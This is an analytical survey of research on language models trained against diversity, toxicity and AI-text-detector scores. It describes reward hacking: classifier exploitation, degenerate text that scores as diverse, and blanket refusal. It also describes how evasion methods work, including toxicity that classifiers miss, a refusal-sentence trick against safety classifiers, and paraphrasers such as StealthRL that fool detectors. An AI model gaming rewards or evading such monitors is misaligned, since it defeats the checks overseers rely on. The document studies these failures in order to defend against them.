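The word-sequence reward increased the number of distinct answers to open-ended prompts from 2.08 to 3.59, so answers that differ in wording sometimes differ in meaning. Rewarding diversity with DARLING's classifier increased the number much more, but the benchmark counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same human judgements, so it might well share any errors the policy learned to exploit. The mathematics results are more independent of those judgements. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries rose by more than seven percentage points over the run without a diversity reward, which new wording alone could not have produced.

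The classifier may still have encouraged some new explanations for unchanged answers. Asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose 53 four times. After DARLING training it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, each time with a different explanation, and three of the four explanations attributed the number to a cryptographically strong random number generator. Asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, it recommended the same brand twice for different reasons. Li and colleagues count these varied explanations as a benefit. But a model might also earn the reward this way without giving a new answer, because a classifier trained to detect whether a second response adds new information may count a new justification for an old choice.

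### Reworded questions in self-play

The second experiment uses self-play: one copy of a language model writes mathematics questions and another learns by answering them. The question-writer's reward is highest when the solver's answers agree about half the time, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. A penalty for repetition reduces the reward. R-Zero, an earlier system, groups the questions in a training batch by BLEU similarity and bases each question's penalty on the size of its group.

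*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's penalty fell from one round of training to the next even as its questions came to require more similar reasoning. The researchers had a language model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, replaced the names with generic variables, and compared embeddings of the programs. By this measure, questions became more similar both within and across rounds. In one pair of examples, both questions ask how many ways there are to paint a row of houses so that no two neighbouring houses share a colour. The story and the numbers of houses and colours differ, but the questions require much the same reasoning.

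This is close to paraphrasing around a penalty on wording, except that the questions share a method of solution rather than a meaning. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the behavior, because there was no R-Zero run without the penalty, and a question-writer that has found a kind of question that earns high reward might keep writing variants of it anyway.

Three of the printed examples ask, in only slightly different words, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. Li, He and colleagues present them as duplicates that BLEU would miss. But the first two share a run of 14 words, and a simple calculation gives them a BLEU score of about 0.7 out of 1, which is not especially low. The better explanation is that the questions came from different rounds and R-Zero's penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the question-writer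 didn't have to reword them to avoid the penalty.

A penalty that compares a model's output only with its most recent outputs encourages cycling. In an early example, a visual-dialogue model from 2019 alternated between two states, which kept each state far from the one just before it even though the same two kept recurring.

R-Diverse extends the memory and changes what the penalty compares. It stores the program embeddings of earlier questions and subtracts

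0.5·max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5·max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

from the reward for each new question. Both terms have the same form as the thresholded penalty defined at the start. The highest similarity catches a near copy of a single earlier question, and the average discourages questions in an area that the history already covers densely. Removing either term lowered the solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 52.6 to about 50.6. Removing the translation into programs, so that the penalty compared the questions themselves, lowered it to 50.8.

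R-Diverse is the only system here that applies a thresholded embedding penalty and also reports a separate judgement of repetition. GPT-4o compared each new question with its three nearest neighbours in the store and decided whether it was a duplicate. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse. These shares are high partly because GPT-4o was instructed to be strict, to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, and to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same technique. The store also grows each round, making matches more likely, so R-Diverse's small fall is a little more impressive than it looks.

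The policy apparently did not learn to evade the penalty, but the test would have missed some ways of doing so. GPT-4o received only the neighbours that the embeddings picked out, so it might never have received a duplicate that the embedding model missed. Training was also short, with five steps for the question-writer in each of five rounds, which leaves a policy little time to find a rare evasion. Comparing programs instead of questions should still make evasion harder. Translation removes most of the effect of a new story or sentence structure, so the policy would have to write questions that led the translator to produce a different program for the same method.

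### Diversity that turned out to be nonsense

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds with no set topic. In one condition, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during the conversation, using an embedding reward for moving away from what had come before. Measured semantic diversity rose sharply, while the supply of new vocabulary soon levelled off. At first glance, this suggests that an embedding reward can produce new meaning without new words, which is the reverse of what rewording would produce.

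The transcripts show that the models had stopped writing language. One run consisted largely of variations on "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code and unrelated words. Another repeated scraps of mathematical notation. Vocabulary levelled off because each run kept reusing a limited stock of tokens, and distance between runs increased because each had settled on different nonsense.

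Distance from the start of the conversation was also misleading. Training raised the distance from the first ten rounds by 0.40 on average. When Kong and colleagues measured distance from rounds 11 to 20 instead, the increase was 0.09 and no longer statistically significant. The policy had switched early on to a very different kind of text and then mostly kept producing it.

The reward made this outcome likely. For each possible contribution, it was

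0.7·log(1 − s₁) + 0.3·log(1 − s₂)

plus a tiny constant inside each logarithm. Here s₁ is the similarity to the previous two rounds and to the other speakers, and s₂ is the similarity to the first three rounds. As with Kassem's rewards, there was no threshold, so moving further away always paid, and there was no term for sense or relevance. Only a KL penalty of weight 0.1 opposed the drift. By the formula for the best policy, lowering both similarities from 0.9 to 0.5 would multiply an output's odds by 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Going on to 0.1 would multiply them by another 357. Ordinary conversation can't easily get that far from itself, but random fragments can.

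The untrained conversations in the same study are more relevant to paraphrase. Across five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, vocabulary kept growing for 1,000 rounds while the meaning stayed close to where it began. The average cosine distance between the second half of a conversation and its first ten rounds was only 0.19. When Kong and colleagues compared the models' conversations with Reddit discussions of the same topic and length, the Reddit discussions covered a wider range of content. Language models can therefore keep finding new words for much the same content even without a penalty, which makes a control run without the penalty more important.

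Nonsense can get either a high or a low diversity score from embeddings, so a designer can't rely on the score to detect it. Kong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, which makes a model choose less likely tokens. One model's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its semantic diversity within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This near-random text all ended up in much the same place in the embedding space, whereas the trained models' nonsense moved far away.

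Kong and colleagues also tried a similarity penalty without any training. At each step, they took a Llama model's 5 to 15 most probable next tokens and penalized those that would bring its reply closer to recent conversation. The penalty combined the model's own internal representations with a small embedding model. They measured the results with a different embedding model, which is useful because a policy that merely exploited errors in the first would score less well on the second. Diversity within a conversation was 0.11 with the penalty and 0.14 without it, and diversity between conversations was 0.11 with the penalty and 0.21 without it.

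The penalty may have led the model to reword what it had already said, but we can't tell from these figures. The penalised version always picked the highest-scoring token, while the ordinary version sampled at random, and removing randomness would by itself make separate conversations more alike. Kong and colleagues also don't report whether similarity fell in the embedding model that the penalty used. A fall there but not in the other model would have been good evidence that the model was putting the same content into new words.

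## Training models against toxicity classifiers

Penalising a language model with a toxicity classifier mostly makes its text less toxic, according to human raters and classifiers not used in training. The toxic text that remains tends to be harder for classifiers to catch. The models that kept their text toxic while evading classifiers did so because researchers also rewarded them for toxicity.

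### Filters, rewards and learned cues

A toxicity classifier can work as a filter or as a reward. A filter scores finished outputs, discards those above a threshold and leaves the model as it was. A reward changes the model itself, because training subtracts the classifier's score:

R(y) = r(y) − λ·P(toxic | y)

Here P(toxic | y) is the classifier's estimated probability that the output y is toxic. This penalty has no threshold, so a policy can still reduce it by lowering the probability from 0.4 to 0.1.

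Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are toxic and the classifier misses a fifth of those. Filtering out the flagged outputs leaves 2 toxic outputs for every 90 harmless ones, so 2.2% of the remaining outputs are toxic. By the formula for the best policy, a heavy penalty gives the same 2.2% if the missed outputs and the harmless ones earn equal rewards, because their relative odds stay the same. The missed outputs come to dominate only if toxic text earns more task reward than harmless text, for example when a prompt asks for an insult and the model is rewarded for complying.

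A classifier has different blind spots from an embedding model because it learns which words and patterns go with a label in its training data, whereas a similarity penalty measures closeness to one text b. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset used to train safety classifiers in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful requests, 10,651 were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A classifier trained on this data can learn that a reply is safe if it is worded like a refusal.

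They tested this by adding a refusal sentence to harmful replies and changing nothing else. WildGuard, a classifier trained on that dataset, caught 67% of the harmful replies before the addition and about 30% with the most effective refusal sentence. Adding unrelated sentences had almost no effect. Two classifiers trained on a wider variety of harmless replies were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to unrelated sentences.

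Adding one sentence to a copy of b would do little against an embedding penalty, because the result is still very similar to b. Heavy rewording lowers similarity, but it might not evade a toxicity classifier if the new words are also associated with the toxic label.

### What people said about early detoxified models

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) tested three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic without reinforcement learning. The first removed training documents that Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, scored above a limit. The second filtered the model's outputs with another classifier, allowing up to four attempts. The third steered the model's internal activity towards text that a third, much simpler classifier rated as harmless.

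All three together worked very well by Perspective's own scores. With toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 87% to 8%. With harmless prompts, it fell from 44% to 1%.

A low score could mean that the text had really changed, that the classifier was missing toxicity, or that the model was avoiding whole topics. Human ratings mainly support the first explanation, because average toxicity as judged by people fell along with the classifier's scores. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the strictest data filter cut the average human toxicity rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in what the paper calls White-aligned English.

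For toxic prompts, among outputs the classifier scored below 0.25, the correlation between human and classifier scores rose from 0.32 for the original model to 0.59 after the strictest data filter. If the models had mostly learned to hide toxicity, raters should have found it among these low-scoring outputs, and the correlation should have fallen.

The scores instead became unreliable at the high end. Among outputs scored above 0.75, the same correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.13. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that the classifier still rated as probably toxic were false alarms, as one would expect once toxic outputs are rarer than the classifier's mistakes on harmless text. The printed examples include a beer description and an advertisement for music lessons.

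However, these methods optimize only weakly against the classifier. Choosing the best of four outputs rarely turns up an unusual way to evade it, and filtering the training data doesn't reward a model for finding one.

The models did avoid some subjects. In one example from Welbl and colleagues, the original model continued a prompt about "the 99%" by calling them losers, while the filtered model wrote about the Apple Watch.

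The model also became worse at predicting harmless text. After the strictest data filter, its loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic and by 7% on the least likely. Loss rose more for text about actresses than about actors, for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also found this dialect gap. Perspective had scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned English tweets, so the models probably inherited some of the classifier's bias.

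Loss also may not reveal this kind of avoidance. If an output filter lets through an unwanted document of n tokens with probability ε, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and a 500-token article, this limit is about 0.04, less than a quarter of the rise that the strictest data filter caused on the most harmless documents. A filter could therefore block practically everything a model writes about actresses while barely changing its average loss on articles about them.

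### Rewarding toxicity that classifiers miss

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, deliberately rewarded a model for evading toxicity classifiers, to test whether it could imply something toxic without saying it openly. Their experiment shows what a model can learn to do, but ordinary detoxification uses a very different reward.

They first fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on implicitly toxic replies written by GPT-3.5-turbo. They then trained a reward model to score implicitly toxic text above both openly toxic and harmless text. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model with PPO, using the reward model's score minus the toxicity score from an existing classifier called BAD, with a KL penalty. Human annotators judged which of the resulting model's replies to 311 test prompts were toxic.

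The BAD classifier missed 64% of the model's toxic replies before reinforcement learning and 90% afterwards. The average miss rate of four classifiers not used in training rose from 80% to 86%, so the model already had most of its ability to evade those four before reinforcement learning. Perspective missed 97% of the toxic replies that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote when given only a prompt and no extra training.

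Wen and colleagues also trained policies with only one part of the reward. Multiplying the share of toxic replies by the average miss rate of the five classifiers gives the share of all replies that were toxic and missed:

| Reward | Toxic | Toxic and missed | Toxic and caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54% | 41% | 13% |
| Classifier penalty only | 21% | 18% | 3% |
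| Implicit toxicity only | 55% | 45% | 10% |
| Both | 59% | 51% | 8% |

The run with only the classifier penalty is the closest to ordinary detoxification. It cut the number of toxic replies from 168 to 65, and the number that classifiers missed fell by more than half. The test was demanding because the policy had already been trained to hide toxicity. The remaining toxic replies got past classifiers more often, 86% of the time compared with 77% before, but with only 65 replies that rise is uncertain.

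Training reduced the share of toxic replies to 21%. A perfect filter based on BAD's verdicts would have removed the toxic replies that BAD caught, but about 43% of the remaining replies would have been toxic. Training probably did better because the penalty used BAD's probability instead of its verdict, so a toxic reply that narrowly escaped detection was still penalized more than a harmless one.

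Once implicit toxicity was rewarded, the policy scored lower if it avoided the classifier penalty by writing harmless replies. Under those conditions, adding the penalty raised missed toxicity from 45% of replies to 51% (last two rows). The third row is a control run without the penalty, which most experiments on similarity penalties lack. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that penalising a score can push a policy towards text that is harder to detect but still contains the unwanted content. It isn't evidence of paraphrase in the strict sense, because annotators judged whether each reply was toxic, not whether it meant the same as an earlier one.

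*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language successor, got similar results with a newer model and GRPO. Its reward combined a score for evading one detector with a quality score that gave credit for keeping the harmful intent. On 1,361 test contexts, the number of toxic replies rose from 725 to 1,055. Seven detectors kept out of training, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, missed 59.5% of the toxic replies before reinforcement learning and 68.4% after. Human raters confirmed the text was still harmful. Disguising the characters afterwards raised the miss rate only to 69.5%, so most of the increase came from the change in wording. These figures may overstate the problem in practice, because the detectors saw each reply without the conversation it answered, and an implied insult often depends on context.

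### Using evasive text to improve classifiers

Evasive text is also useful as training data. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier on BAD's training data plus 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from the trained policy. It caught 79% of the policy's toxic replies, while BAD, built on the same small network, caught 10%. Without the policy's replies in its training data, it still caught 72%, so the GPT-3.5-turbo replies accounted for most of the improvement.

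The new classifier also caught slightly more of the toxic text in BAD's own test set, 78% against 75%. But all these figures measure only how much toxic text was caught. Wen and colleagues don't report the new classifier's false alarm rate, so some of the gain could have come from flagging more text of every kind. They also didn't train a new policy against the improved classifier, so it is unclear how long the improvement would last. Kang and colleagues likewise report a more robust detector after training on their generated text.

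Kassem and Saad aimed from the start to strengthen classifiers. They trained a policy to paraphrase film reviews, news stories, hate speech and offensive tweets. Half of its reward came from lowering a classifier's confidence in the correct label, and the other half came from the two-way entailment check described earlier.

Five classifiers correctly labelled 63% to 90% of the paraphrases when the paraphraser had no reinforcement learning, but only 35% to 42% when it did. The paraphrases produced with reinforcement learning had an average entailment score of about 0.90 but an average cosine similarity of only 0.71 to 0.74. These similarities were measured with all-mpnet-base, the embedding model that missed close paraphrases most often in Tacheny's tests. A similarity penalty with a threshold of 0.8 would probably have missed many of these paraphrases.

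The entailment score was part of the reward, though, so it isn't independent evidence that the meaning survived. People checked 36 of the paraphrased film reviews and found that 26 kept the original sentiment. In the other ten, the classifier's apparent mistake may have been the correct label for the new text. Keeping the sentiment is much easier than keeping the full meaning, and nobody checked the hate speech or the offensive tweets this way.

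Adding the paraphrases to the classifiers' training data raised accuracy on such paraphrases by about 8 percentage points on average, but it remained below 50%. On the ordinary test sets for hate and offensive speech, accuracy improved in six of eight comparisons and fell in two, both with the same classifier. In one hate-speech case, the policy never learned an effective way to fool the classifier.

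### Recent detoxification by reinforcement learning

Developers now often use safety classifiers, which cover much more than rude language, as rewards in ordinary training. The clearest recent test is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), where a 4-billion-parameter model earned reward according to the verdicts of a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. To detect exploitation, the developers judged the results with two other models, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B. These are the results with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off:

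| Reward | Unsafe according to WildGuard | Unsafe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.3% | 52.5% | 12.9% |
| Classifier only | 0.0% | 0.3% | 96.6% |
| Classifier, helpfulness and a penalty for refusing | 1.9% | 13.5% | 5.3% |

When the classifier was the only reward, the policy refused nearly everything. This is the simplest form of avoidance, and it would have looked like a complete success if only safety had been measured. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) addresses the same problem by adding harmless and ambiguous prompts to training and rewarding the model for completing those tasks.

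The combined reward made the model much safer according to both judges, but the size of the improvement differed between them. Before training, Qwen3-235B rated at least 17.2% of replies unsafe that WildGuard rated safe, since that is the gap between their totals. After training, the figure was between 11.6% and 13.5%. Replies that WildGuard missed had therefore become less common, but they made up at least 86% of those Qwen3-235B still rated unsafe. In Wen and colleagues' study, the run with only a classifier penalty had much the same result.

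The policy may have moved towards text that small safety classifiers tend to miss, or Qwen3-235B may apply a stricter standard to borderline replies. Human ratings could settle this, but the developers report none for these outputs. They also didn't test whether the policy had learned the refusal shortcut, which Feng and colleagues found in two other sizes of Qwen3Guard.

Other work trains models to rewrite toxic sentences politely, usually with a reward or score that includes similarity to the original. The competition described in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) multiplied a classifier's output by a cosine similarity and a fluency score. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trained a rewriter with GRPO, using a toxicity classifier and embedding similarity. The rewriter beat humans on a similar combined score, but its rewrites aren't necessarily better. The human versions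 averaged only 77 out of 100 for similarity, perhaps because people reword freely, so a policy can outscore them by staying closer to the original wording.

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had 31 people compare two kinds of rewrite for 60 toxic sentences, one where a prompted model changed only the marked toxic words and one where it rewrote the sentence freely. The narrow edits had a higher average BERTScore (0.91 against 0.86) on the half of the sentences where Park measured it, but the free rewrites removed more toxicity. Raters preferred the free rewrite for 39 sentences and the narrow edit for 15, with no clear winner for the other six. Raters who chose free rewrites most often said that the narrow edit left harm behind, while those who chose narrow edits most often said that the free rewrite changed too much.

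An automatic score that combined toxicity reduction with BERTScore could favour or disfavour narrow edits, depending on the weights. Narrow edits won 87% of comparisons when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity reduction counted. Park did no reinforcement learning, but a policy trained on such a score would presumably learn the faults of whichever kind of edit the weights favoured.

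Ordinary detoxification by reinforcement learning still rarely uses human ratings, and some recent work relies on much the same measures as in 2021. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which rewrites the training data instead of using reinforcement learning, measures how often at least one of 25 outputs scores above 0.5 on an automatic classifier.

### What carries over to similarity penalties

The task reward should also matter when the penalty is based on similarity. A classifier penalty alone mostly removed toxic content, because the policy lost no reward by being harmless. Evasion increased when the task reward favoured that content, as in the worked example where changing the content halved the task reward. A similarity penalty is therefore most likely to produce paraphrase when the text to avoid is also the best answer to the prompt.

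The amount of evasion may not carry over to similarity penalties, which may be easier to evade than a toxicity classifier. No study has compared the two directly. A toxicity classifier learns from thousands of examples of a whole category, so a toxic reply has to differ from most of them to escape detection. A similarity penalty covers only the region around b, so one faithful rewording below the threshold is enough. The thresholded version also stops applying at that point, whereas training on the classifier's probability still favoured harmless text over toxic text that had escaped detection.

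The refusal shortcut and the bias against African-American English depend on the classifier's training data, so there is no reason to expect either from a similarity penalty. Such a penalty can still suppress harmless text if that text shares a topic with b.

Evasion learned against one classifier also worked against others, probably because the classifiers had learned similar cues. Embedding models also share blind spots. All seven that Frias tested reacted strongly to heavy rewording, so a second embedding model could miss the same paraphrases as the first. Detectors of AI-written text raise a different problem because they classify text by origin instead of content. The classifiers platforms use to moderate posts are closer to the toxicity classifiers here, since people who reword a post to get past them usually want readers to understand it.

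## Training paraphrasers against detectors of AI-written text

Reinforcement learning can teach a small language model to rewrite text so that detectors of AI-written text rarely flag it. In one experiment, the rewrites lost much of the original content, but their embedding similarity to the original stayed at 0.90. In another, the rewrites seem to have kept the content even though their BERTScore fell.

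Most of the recent experiments involve two scores. The policy is trained to lower a detector's score, and a similarity score is meant to preserve the meaning or at least check whether it changed. The results can therefore reveal cases where the similarity score is high despite a change of meaning, and cases where it is low even though the text is a faithful paraphrase. Only the low scores for faithful paraphrases would help a policy evade a similarity penalty.

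### Early experiments

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) generated pairs of texts with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and used a detector to pick the more human-looking text in each pair. They then trained the model to favor the chosen texts, with a KL penalty. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63 for a detector released by OpenAI, while the model became only slightly worse at predicting human text.

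With a weaker KL penalty, AUROC fell to 0.28, but GPT-4 judged the trained model's text more fluent than the original model's in only 41% of comparisons. Another policy, trained with a similarly weak penalty against a commercial detector, wrote nonsense.

The policies that fooled their own detector the most did worst against the others. One reduced the AUROC of its target, Winston AI, to 0.20, but its median AUROC across five detectors was 0.78, slightly higher than before training. A policy trained against Originality.ai, which was harder to fool, had a median of 0.62. A detector that is easy to fool probably relies on cues that other detectors don't use.

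These policies wrote new text instead of rewriting existing text, so they had no original meaning to preserve. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) trained paraphrasers, each rewarded only for a low score from one detector and constrained by a KL penalty. The median embedding similarity between rewrite and original was still about 0.94 or higher for all six policies. David and Gervais noticed occasional changes of meaning, mostly in technical text. They measured similarity with a small model from the E5 family, and in Tacheny's tests another E5 model gave most of the looser pairs a cosine above 0.8, so 0.94 is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it seems.

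Transfer was uneven here too. The policy trained against Originality.ai evaded six detectors 95% of the time on average, while the one trained against OpenAI's detector averaged 32%. OpenAI's detector had missed every AI-written test text before training began, so its scores probably gave the policy little to learn from. The system also chose the least detectable of several rewrites, so training alone doesn't explain these rates.

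### High similarity with much of the meaning gone

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter paraphraser against two detectors at once and added a reward for embedding similarity to the original. They tested it on 14,656 AI-written passages, with two further detectors that played no part in training. RoBERTa (OpenAI's detector) and MAGE are classifiers trained on labelled examples, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars rely on how probable a text is under language models. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

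| Detector | Used in training | Original | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Average | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The same model produced the plain paraphrases without the training, so the gap between the last two columns is mostly due to the training rather than to paraphrasing itself.

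After training, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.43, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but MAGE and Binoculars were both far from chance, at 0.89 and 0.06. Binoculars nearly always rated the rewrites as more human than text by real people. A version that also flagged implausibly human scores might catch many of these rewrites.

Ranganath and Ramesh checked in several ways whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Their entailment score is the lower of two probabilities, that the original entails the rewrite and that the rewrite entails the original, so it is high only if both are likely. They also asked a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well each rewrite kept the meaning. For comparison, they tested AuthorMist and a method that swaps letters for lookalikes.

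| Rewrite | Embedding similarity | BERTScore | Mutual entailment | Rated meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 4.06 |
| AuthorMist | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 3.70 |
| Lookalike letters | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 2.92 |
| StealthRL | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 2.64 |

StealthRL's rewrites score slightly lower than ordinary paraphrases on embedding similarity but far lower on mutual entailment. Their average entailment score of 0.32 means that at least 37% of them scored below 0.5, and the true share is probably much higher. The detection rates therefore include many texts that evaded a detector but no longer conveyed what the original did.

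StealthRL's low entailment scores appear to reflect a real loss of meaning, although entailment models can score unusual writing inaccurately. Its rewrites had about six times the GPT-2 perplexity of plain paraphrases, but the texts with lookalike letters had almost as high a perplexity and still scored 0.85 for entailment. The language model's ratings also point to a loss of meaning.

The similarity reward did little to prevent this loss. It had a tenth of the detector reward's weight, and its influence was smaller still because Ranganath and Ramesh rescaled the detector reward so that an improvement of one standard deviation counted as 1. Letting embedding similarity fall from 0.97 to 0.90 lowered the total reward by only 0.007, so almost any gain in evasion outweighed it. AuthorMist kept more of the meaning with no similarity reward, although the four detectors still caught 20% of its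 rewrites on average.

It is unclear whether a heavier weight on similarity would have helped. In a small preliminary comparison, similarity was 0.970 with the chosen weight and 0.968 with three times that weight. It was no higher when similarity was the only reward. These embeddings may have varied too little among ordinary paraphrases for the policy to learn much from them.

The preliminary and final results also differ without explanation. On 1,000 AI-written passages, the version that Ranganath and Ramesh selected had an embedding similarity of 0.97 and a writing-quality rating of 4.10 out of 5. In the full test, the figures were 0.90 and 2.51. These are closer to the figures for an earlier version trained without the similarity reward, which were 0.91 and 1.63. A mix-up between versions is one possible explanation. Repeating the full test with different random seeds gave nearly identical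 detection rates, but every repeat used the same trained model, so this doesn't rule out a mix-up.

### A minimum BERTScore

Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed similarity weight with a constraint enforced by an adjustable multiplier. Their method, Detector Evasion Policy Optimization (DEPO), minimizes a detector's score while keeping the average BERTScore at or above 0.85. They chose that threshold so that ordinary paraphrases would meet it.

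They compared DEPO with policies trained with no similarity reward or with a fixed-weight one. All were trained against the MAGE detector. The detection rates below are at a 1% false positive rate. A language model rated how well 300 rewrites from each policy kept the meaning.

| Policy | BERTScore | Rated meaning (out of 5) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase, no training | 0.854 | 4.96 | 72.4% |
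| Evasion only | 0.798 | 4.89 | 0.5% |
| Small fixed weight on similarity | 0.805 | 4.86 | 0.6% |
| Medium fixed weight | 0.834 | 4.93 | 4.7% |
| Large fixed weight | 0.837 | 4.90 | 33.2% |
| DEPO, minimum of 0.85 | 0.857 | 4.94 | 4.3% |

In a second setting, with different texts and a different detector, DEPO ended at 0.850, while a policy trained only for evasion fell to 0.775. DEPO is designed to end close to the minimum similarity, because it trades any similarity above that minimum for more evasion. The threshold clearly constrained the policy, but the result is not evidence that the policy found a weakness in BERTScore.

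Fixed weights controlled the average less precisely. Raising the weight from medium to large increased BERTScore by only 0.003 but made the rewrites seven times as likely to be detected. Each weight was run only once, so some of that could be chance.

Wang and colleagues also tried other similarity minimums. With a minimum of 0.80, the policy ended at 0.811 and evaded the detector better than with 0.85. With 0.90, it ended at 0.909 and evasion almost disappeared. Plain paraphrases averaged 0.854, so a minimum of 0.90 rules out much ordinary rewording and keeps the policy close to the original wording.

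The evasion-only policy is the most informative about similarity penalties. Its BERTScore was well below that of plain paraphrase, but a language model's rating of how well it preserved meaning fell only from 4.96 to 4.89. If the ratings are accurate, training moved the policy towards faithful rewrites that BERTScore undervalues. The ratings are so near the maximum that they may not reflect small changes of fact, and Wang and colleagues ran no entailment check. But the same model gave StealthRL's rewrites 2.94, so it could at least detect large losses of meaning.

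### Two measurements of StealthRL

Ranganath and Ramesh report a BERTScore of 0.868 for StealthRL, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.613 on texts from the same benchmark. Part of the gap comes from a difference in scale, because BERTScore depends on the language model that supplies the token embeddings. Plain paraphrases also scored lower in the second paper, at 0.854 compared with 0.926 in the first. But StealthRL scored 0.06 below plain paraphrases in the first paper and 0.24 below them in the second, so scale doesn't explain the whole gap.

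The two papers disagree much less about meaning, which was rated 2.64 out of 5 in Ranganath and Ramesh's test and 2.94 in Wang and colleagues'. Ranganath and Ramesh describe StealthRL as a stress test for detectors, not as a paraphraser of normal quality. Both papers therefore support the conclusion that the policy lost a good deal of content, and they disagree mainly about how much that loss lowers BERTScore.

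Omission could explain part of the loss. The one StealthRL rewrite that Wang and colleagues print keeps only the first sentence of the passage. A rewrite like that doesn't entail the original, so mutual entailment would be close to zero, but embedding similarity could still be fairly high because the subject is the same. It would also pass Ranganath and Ramesh's automatic validity check, which requires only ten words and sets a maximum length. However, the six rewrites in Ranganath and Ramesh's own paper are complete and mostly faithful. Wang and colleagues may have run the model differently or used another version of it, and seven examples are too few to tell which kind of rewrite is typical.

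### The KL penalty and the number of trained parameters

An entry in the 2026 ELOQUENT competition shows how much the outcome can depend on the KL penalty. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write texts that a substitute detector would accept as human, because the competition's own detectors were secret. They trained either all the model's parameters or only low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. The table gives the share of 66 texts that evaded the substitute detector:

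| KL penalty | All parameters | Adapters only |
|---|---|---|
| None | Repeated tokens, not scored | 80.3% |
| Small | 98.5% | 9.1% |
| Twice as large | 80.3% | 0% |

The untrained model evaded the detector once in 66 attempts. When the researchers trained all the parameters without a KL penalty, the model produced degenerate text. A small penalty prevented this, and the model could still evade the detector. When they trained only adapters, the same penalty prevented most of the evasion.

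The system could make up to ten attempts at each text and keep the least detectable one. With a single attempt, the best policy's rate fell from 98.5% to 59.1%. Its texts were also about a third shorter than the original model's, with a narrower vocabulary and more repeated phrases. Tommasel and Rodriguez neither rewarded nor measured relevance, so the experiment can't show whether the texts still followed the prompts.

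StealthRL and DEPO both learned to evade detectors using adapters and KL penalties of about the same nominal size as the small one in Tommasel and Rodriguez's experiment, so that experiment doesn't show that adapters are generally too weak for this. StealthRL and DEPO started from a request to paraphrase, which already lowers detection a little, whereas Tommasel and Rodriguez's model started with almost no evasive texts to reinforce. That could explain the different results, but so could the detectors or other details of the training.

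Their two entries came sixth and seventh in the competition. The gains from training against one substitute detector had carried over only partly to unseen detectors, much as Nicks and colleagues had found for some of their policies.

### How detectors can respond

Nicks and colleagues argued that robust detection may be impossible in practice, because anyone can use a new detector as a training reward. One response is to train the detector on evasive text from the start. RADAR, as described in *DAMAGE* (2025), trains a detector and a paraphraser against each other.

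RADAR withstands some attacks. In Wang and colleagues' test, it flagged 99% of StealthRL's rewrites and 72% of the unmodified passages. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues, 2025) tested it against Llama models trained to prefer human news articles to their own. At 1% false positives, RADAR's detection rate fell from 93% to 62% for one such model and 32% for another. The rate for another classifier, LLM-DetectAIve, fell from 31% to below 2% for both models.

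When Wang and colleagues trained directly against RADAR, its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 37% to 4%, with the average BERTScore held at 0.85. RADAR's advantage also depends on the kind of text. It did badly on scientific abstracts even before Pedrotti and colleagues changed the models.

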